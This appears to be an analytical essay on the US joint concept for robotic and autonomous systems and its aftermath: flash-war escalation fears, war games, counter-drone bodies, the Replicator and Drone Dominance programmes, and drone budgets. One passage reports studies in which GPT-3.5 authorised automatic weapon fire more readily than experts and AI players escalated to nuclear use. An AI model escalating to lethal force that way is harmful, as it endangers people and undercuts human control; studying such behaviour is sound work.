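Suppose American and Chinese drones are patrolling the same strait, all authorized to return fire. One misidentifies a flare as a missile launch and shoots. The other side's drones fire back within a second, and nearby ships treat the exchange as an attack. Sailors on both sides could die before any officer understands the first shot. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars". The phrase recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated stock trading, one of the department's examples of progress, helped send American share prices plunging for a few minutes.

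RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their machines' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This combination is alarming because a commander who raises the setting to look determined also removes the person who might stop the shooting. However, RAND called the work exploratory, and a war game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

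Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, reported their design in much more detail. They divided 107 national security experts into 21 teams, which advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis where a US carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team chose a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and whether its crew's training was high or low. In the second move, every team learned that the weapon had killed members of the Chinese militia. China then sought either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, again at random.

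China's posture significantly affected the experts' choices. The crew's training did not, and there was only weak evidence that the weapon's accuracy did. With about five teams in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it would be worrying if experts wrote the same rules for accurate and inaccurate weapons.

The game is weaker evidence about tempo, because the researchers scripted the accident, never varied the weapon's speed, and gave the players a whole move to consider their response. In a real flash war, they would not get that move. The experiment does suggest that if people have time to think after an accident, the other side's behaviour still influences what they do.

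The same researchers had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play the game, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically. This matters for decision aids, but the models are old and the cause of such behaviour is disputed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. The players found ways out of the crisis until the designers gave one side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its terms, after which the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation, rather than the models' dispositions, though they ran only three versions of the game a few times each. If they are right, commanders could reduce the danger by carefully choosing the objectives they give a model.

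#### Replies to the fear of flash wars

Leaders may see the danger and hold back. Harvard's Belfer Center expects senior policymakers to limit autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see clearly how advanced AI models reach their decisions. It also estimates that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence are at least five years from being ready. Scharre is less confident that restraint will last, and thinks the incentive to act faster will eventually push people out of the loop, though over decades. People may also lose control without deciding to give it up. CNAS (2026) warns that as machines take on more tasks, humans will not be able to supervise them all effectively.

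*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that can always retaliate has less reason to panic. This could stop a flash war from becoming nuclear, but it would do little to protect the sailors in the strait.

Safety rules address the strait more directly. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game on encounters with unmanned aircraft and vessels, and that its experts concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols even if China refused or cheated. Such rules might slow operations slightly, but they would make an accidental first shot less likely, which helps even if the other side doesn't reciprocate.

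The case for faster decisions is therefore strongest in defence against incoming missiles, where a slow decision comes too late. Hall argued that even there, the record of automatic weapons such as the Phalanx showed a need for safeguards against unintentional escalation. The department listed machine speed as an advantage across military operations without mentioning either point.

The war in Ukraine also suggests that the concept emphasised the wrong kind of speed. Most drones there are under remote control, so the race that Wheat and Kirichenko describe is mainly to redesign machines within weeks, before the enemy adapts. A joint concept that has to pass through studies, requirements and several directorates is poorly suited to such quick redesign.

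### The missing defence against enemy drones

The Department of Defense called for means to defend against enemy RAS in half a sentence of the Roadmap's summary, and noted in brackets that this was "not the focus of the JCRAS".

The omission is understandable, since the question that Lutz briefed was how the joint force would employ RAS, and one concept cannot cover everything. But the argument assumed that adversaries would have the same technology, and large numbers of cheap machines would be as useful to their commanders as to American ones. The concept also left out one of the best uses of RAS, which is shooting down enemy drones. Ukraine now shoots down Russian attack drones with interceptor drones that cost under $2,000 each, according to the charity that buys some of them. Wheat and Kirichenko put the price of a Shahed-type drone in the tens of thousands of dollars, so the defender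 can miss several times and still spend less than the attacker.

The Pentagon took years to organise a joint response. It set up a joint office for countering small drones in 2020, according to TWZ's *New Pentagon task force aims to accelerate drone defense*, and produced a strategy for countering unmanned systems in December 2024. On 27 August 2025, almost nine years after the JCRAS, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to abolish the joint office and create Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force's commander, Brigadier General Matt Ross, called drones "a defining threat for our time" in the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*.

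The new task force has powers that a joint concept lacks. Small Wars Journal's *Establishment of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025) summarises the order, under which the task force reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, can buy equipment itself and may spend up to $50 million on each new initiative. It oversees all joint research and testing on countering small drones, although the services keep their own programmes.

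By then the threat had reached the United States. Scher (2025) wrote in *Joint Interagency Task Force Integrates Skills, Creates Layered Counter-Drone Defense* that criminal organisations, cartels and terrorist networks were increasingly using small drones inside the country. Vincent (2026) wrote in *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* that observers have documented hundreds of unexplained drone incursions across the country in recent years, some over sensitive military bases. At the task force's summit in August 2026, Ross said there was "a ton of work to do", and officials were still trying to build a national network to detect drones.

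Part of that work is legal and organisational. A soldier can shoot down a drone over a battlefield, but over an American town responsibility may fall to the police, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. In November 2026 five federal departments agreed on a broader approach to coordinating their operations, including a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before it is deployed, as Singsit reported in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (2026). A review in August 2028, after 36 months, will decide whether the task force should continue.

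## What followed from the concept

Few public documents cite the JCRAS, and no public evidence connects it to the large drone programmes that the Pentagon has started since. It may still have had an effect, because outsiders rarely see the studies and requirements that follow a joint concept, and an officer who read the JCRAS in 2017 could have used its ideas in 2023 without citing it. But many people had written about military robots before the JCRAS came out in October 2016, so a later programme could resemble the concept without drawing on it.

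### Documents that cite the concept

The Joint Staff intended an implementation plan for the start of fiscal year 2017, in October 2016. According to *Expand core capabilities in support of military interest*, the plan would integrate RAS across the Defense Department in phases over 15 to 20 years. The work would therefore finish between 2031 and 2036. It is unclear whether the Joint Staff ever issued the plan. The Roadmap came out later, but neither its summary of the concept nor its list of foundational documents mentions a plan. The list also omits a Baseline Assessment Report of December 2016, which, judging by its title, compared existing forces with those proposed in the concept.

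The Roadmap is the clearest result of the concept. A team from across the Department of Defense reviewed more than two dozen documents and drew four themes from the JCRAS, technology trends, and current initiatives: interoperability, autonomy, secure networks, and human-machine collaboration.

Footnotes in the interoperability chapter also cite the JCRAS on common and open architectures, a part of the concept that the Roadmap's two-page summary leaves out. These architectures are shared technical standards for controlling machines and exchanging data. With them, one operator could control several kinds of machine at once, and a component upgrade made for one drone would fit another. The department planned to use open architectures on all new unmanned systems in the mid to far term. Shared standards are a more practical idea than most in the published excerpts, because without them a commander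 can't form teams "in a wide variety of combinations".

The JCRAS probably changed the Roadmap only a little. The department acknowledged that interoperability had long been a priority for unmanned systems, so it would surely have been a theme even without the JCRAS. The Roadmap also used the Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy rather than the Joint Staff's.

The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report put three of the concept's definitions in front of Congress, but that committed nobody to anything.

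#### Australia's human commanded teams

The Australian Defence Force cites the JCRAS for the meaning of "RAS" but has its own central idea. It aims to employ RAS "in human commanded teams" to improve efficiency, increase mass and make better decisions at less risk to personnel, within planned resources. The American wording of March 2016, "integrated teams of RAS and humans", does not specify who commands the teams.

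The Australians distinguish command, which is deciding what a force should accomplish, from control, which is deciding how. Only people command, but a machine may exercise control. A human commander chooses how closely people control each machine, from steering it directly to a setting called "human starts the loop", in which a person sets the limits, launches the machine and then leaves it alone. "Human commanded" therefore means that a person is responsible, but not necessarily that a person approves each attack.

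The concept uses an imaginary aircraft to show how a commander might mix these settings. A person supervises take-off and landing, while the aircraft chooses its own position during the mission. It prepares attacks but waits for a person to approve them. If the link fails, the aircraft does not fire, and it limits its learning so that unchecked identifications don't corrupt its target data. Limiting the learning partly addresses the problem of testing machines that learn in service.

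Australia's treatment of autonomy is clearer than the American one because it separates what a machine can do from what it is allowed to do. A chart plots a machine's technical sophistication on one axis and the degree of human control on the other. Under this scheme, a mine counts as automatic rather than autonomous, however long it is left unsupervised.

The Australian concept also makes countering enemy RAS half of the problem it has to solve, a subject the Joint Staff had set aside. It proposes attacking the machines' perception and control systems, interfering with their data and algorithms, and destroying the platforms. Its foreword credits "the concepts of partner nations" in general, but the concept cites the JCRAS only for a definition, which is weak evidence that the Americans shaped the rest.

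### Documents written alongside it

The Army had written much of its own robotics strategy before the JCRAS was signed. The Roadmap cites a version of the strategy dated 16 May 2016, although the Army did not release the strategy until March 2017, five months after the Joint Staff issued the JCRAS.

The two documents do share an aim. In the strategy's foreword, the U.S. Army promises to use human-machine collaboration to meet the Chairman's goal of giving joint commanders more operational options, which is close to the central idea of the JCRAS. They most likely share this aim because both staffs were responding to the same Chairman, and the staffs may have seen each other's drafts.

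*Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a British paper from the Ministry of Defence's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, also resembles the concept. It argues that future military advantage will depend on integrating people and machines effectively, and it opens with Paul Scharre's statement that the winner of the robotics revolution will be whoever "figures out how to best use it". The JCRAS makes nearly the same claim in its argument for the 2035 force. Scharre published that line in 2014, two years before the Joint Staff issued the concept, so the British could have reached their position without reading the JCRAS.

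### Replicator and the Joint Warfighting Concept

In 2021 Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, approved a Joint Warfighting Concept as a common basis for designing the force. His deputy, Kathleen Hicks, and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, later described what it led to in *Move Fast and Scale*, including a fund for joint experiments to advance the department's concepts. The fund field-tested 23 initial projects, nine of which were mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production. The JCRAS had also called for robust experimentation, but no comparable fund for it is on the public record.

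Hicks announced the Replicator Initiative in August 2023. It first aimed to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning machines cheap enough to lose, in multiple domains within 18 to 24 months. Replicator was to cost about $1 billion over two years. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and troops received the first deliveries in May 2024. A second group added software to let different kinds of machines communicate and work together.

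Replicator looks a lot like the JCRAS. It was an attempt to generate mass with cheap machines, and the second group resembles the concept's varied teams. Hicks also had advisers from J-8, the directorate that produced the JCRAS. But Hicks and Sherman don't credit the JCRAS. The influences they credit include China's military build-up, the needs of commanders in the Indo-Pacific, and Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, who had advocated "precise mass" for a decade. The advisers from J-8 could have passed on the concept's ideas, but after seven years and several rotations of staff this is only a guess.

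Replicator almost certainly missed its deadline of August 2025. Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) in early September that troops had received hundreds of systems. The Washington Times (2025) found that the programme seemed to have fielded only hundreds, although the exact number is classified. A former official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, gave the same figure for June 2025 and said thousands more were on contract.

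Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025, and that they cannot tell whether it met the goal by August. They are hardly neutral judges of their own programme, but they identify a real obstacle in Congress, which passed the fiscal 2024 budget six months late and never passed regular appropriations for fiscal 2025. Even so, a plan that depends on Congress passing budgets on time is risky.

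Replicator continued under other names. By November 2025 the Pentagon had moved all of it to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), within Special Operations Command. The following month, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific called the programme "very much alive" and said his forces were exercising with it.

#### Buying small drones by the hundred thousand

A newer programme, Drone Dominance, buys much smaller machines. Officials testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) that the Pentagon had committed $1.1 billion over 18 months and was about to order 30,000 one-way attack drones for delivery within five months. Soldiers scored the competing designs in live trials, and officials bought from the winners without first writing detailed requirements, which is nearly the opposite of the route a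 joint concept takes.

The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, expected the money to deliver 300,000 drones by 2027, which works out at about $3,700 each. If Replicator's "multiple thousands" meant 3,000, its budget would have allowed about $330,000 per system, including software. A drone weighing under 20 pounds may be excellent for a platoon in a trench but useless across the Taiwan Strait, so the number of drones is a poor measure of which programme gives commanders more.

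The DAWG leads work on larger one-way attack drones and small crewless boats. Wicker told the hearing that US forces had just used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, in Iran. He said the model, called LUCAS, was a reverse-engineered Shahed-136. American strategists had worried in 2017 about competitors who copied quickly, but in this case the United States copied an Iranian design.

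### The Army's robots and platoons

The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle was a crewless vehicle intended to scout and fight alongside crewed armour. It came closer to the JCRAS idea of a human-RAS team than most of the small drones. The Army ended the programme in 2025.

The Army also planned to field human–machine integrated platoons, in which soldiers and robots work together in the same small unit, in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026 and ends on 30 September 2027. These platoons would be a good test of the first precept, but no public document shows that the Army took the idea from the JCRAS.

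A new joint office may now decide what happens to such projects. In June 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth put ground robots, small drones, crewless boats and the software that guides them under a single manager for unmanned systems. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, reports that the founding memo does not specify how this affects programmes already under way in the services.

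### Whether the services still go it alone

A 2020 article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal published for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, criticized the services for each pursuing RAS on its own. The Department of Defense had already acknowledged in the Roadmap that a lack of common requirements and a need for more collaboration across the services were among the main challenges.

The Navy's experience shows why a shared concept was not enough. For years it had been developing a carrier-based drone for surveillance and strikes. In March 2016, the month Lutz briefed the draft JCRAS, the Pentagon told Congress that the aircraft would become a refuelling tanker, now called the MQ-25 Stingray. Hicks and Sherman concede that this may have been the wisest course, but they describe a general belief that the original design had met cultural resistance in the Navy. They also note reports that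 the Joint Staff had earlier pressed for lower requirements, so the services may not deserve all the blame.

Replicator was a compromise between central and service control. Senate appropriators wanted the services to run their own programmes, and Hicks thought reforms lasted longer when the services owned them. The services therefore bought the machines, while Hicks and the Vice Chairman met their leaders every quarter to remove obstacles. At the first meeting, some service leaders asked for more market research, and one worried that the definition of "attritable" would conflict with their service's other plans. But others quickly saw how their existing projects fitted in, which is some evidence against the 2020 complaint.

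Hegseth has since taken much more authority away from the services. The new manager reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and can order the services to move money between programmes, working through the Pentagon's comptroller, or stop any system from reaching the field. The manager's office now also oversees the DAWG and Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the counter-drone body. Scanlon reports that the largest programmes remain outside it, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly with crewed fighters, and the MQ-25. The joint manager therefore still won't control some of the unmanned systems for which teaming matters most.

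The greater speed has also come with less independent oversight. In mid-2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon's independent testing office was watching only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying route. Hegseth had cut that office from 126 civilian jobs to 30. The department had earlier said that teams of people and learning machines would need new test methods, which the cuts make harder to develop.

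On 30 September 2026 Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole joint force. Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that it would have "service-like authorities". It would both buy and operate equipment. Each military department is also creating specialist career paths for autonomous warfare. Joint concepts are meant to encourage such changes to personnel and organisation, but the command does not exist yet. The Pentagon needs legislation from Congress and hopes to establish it on 1 October 2027.

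The 2020 complaint still looks fair, because the department would have had less reason to create so many central bodies in little more than a year if its services had already worked well together. Hegseth's changes may fix the problem, but it is too early to know.

### The money

The Pentagon now requests far more money for unmanned systems than it did when the Joint Staff wrote the concept. Its April 2026 budget request asked for $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms, about 13 times the $4.2 billion it requested for unmanned systems in fiscal 2017. Inflation explains little of the difference, but the two figures cover different categories of spending.

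| Amount | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| $4.245 billion | Unmanned systems of all kinds: $2.04 billion for procurement, $2.0 billion for research and development, $0.2 billion for construction | Request for fiscal 2017 |
| About $1 billion | Replicator's first two years | Plan announced in March 2024 |
| $2.5 billion | A range of small drones | Law passed in July 2025 |
| $53.6 billion | Autonomous drone platforms | Request published in April 2026 |

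The 2017 total includes large remotely piloted aircraft but not the cost of operating them. Scanlon doesn't break down the newer figure, so it is unclear whether it includes either large aircraft or operating costs. The newer figure is also for platforms labelled "autonomous", a term that budget officials may apply broadly.

*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems in October 2026. He wanted Congress to approve it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. This sum probably overlaps with the $53.6 billion, so adding the two would be a mistake.

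The $1.1 billion that Congress has already provided for Drone Dominance is more than twice what the Army requested for all its unmanned systems in fiscal 2017. The JCRAS may have helped bring about this change, but the war in Ukraine explains it much better. At the March hearing, senators and officials repeatedly cited the war as a reason for the programme.

### The concept's status in late 2026

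No public document shows whether the JCRAS is still in force. The Joint Staff has not publicly announced a replacement, but the Director of the Joint Staff could have archived the concept without public notice. The Joint Warfighting Concept may have absorbed the useful parts of the JCRAS, but a broad concept for fighting a major war does not automatically cancel a narrower one on robotic and autonomous systems.

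The JCRAS has probably lapsed in practice. In July 2026 the Pentagon announced a new manager for unmanned systems. Its statement, which appears in Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), traced the change to presidential orders of 2025 and a memorandum that Hegseth signed that July. The statement did not mention the JCRAS, although the office's purpose, to bring the services' robots together, would have been familiar to the J-8 team.
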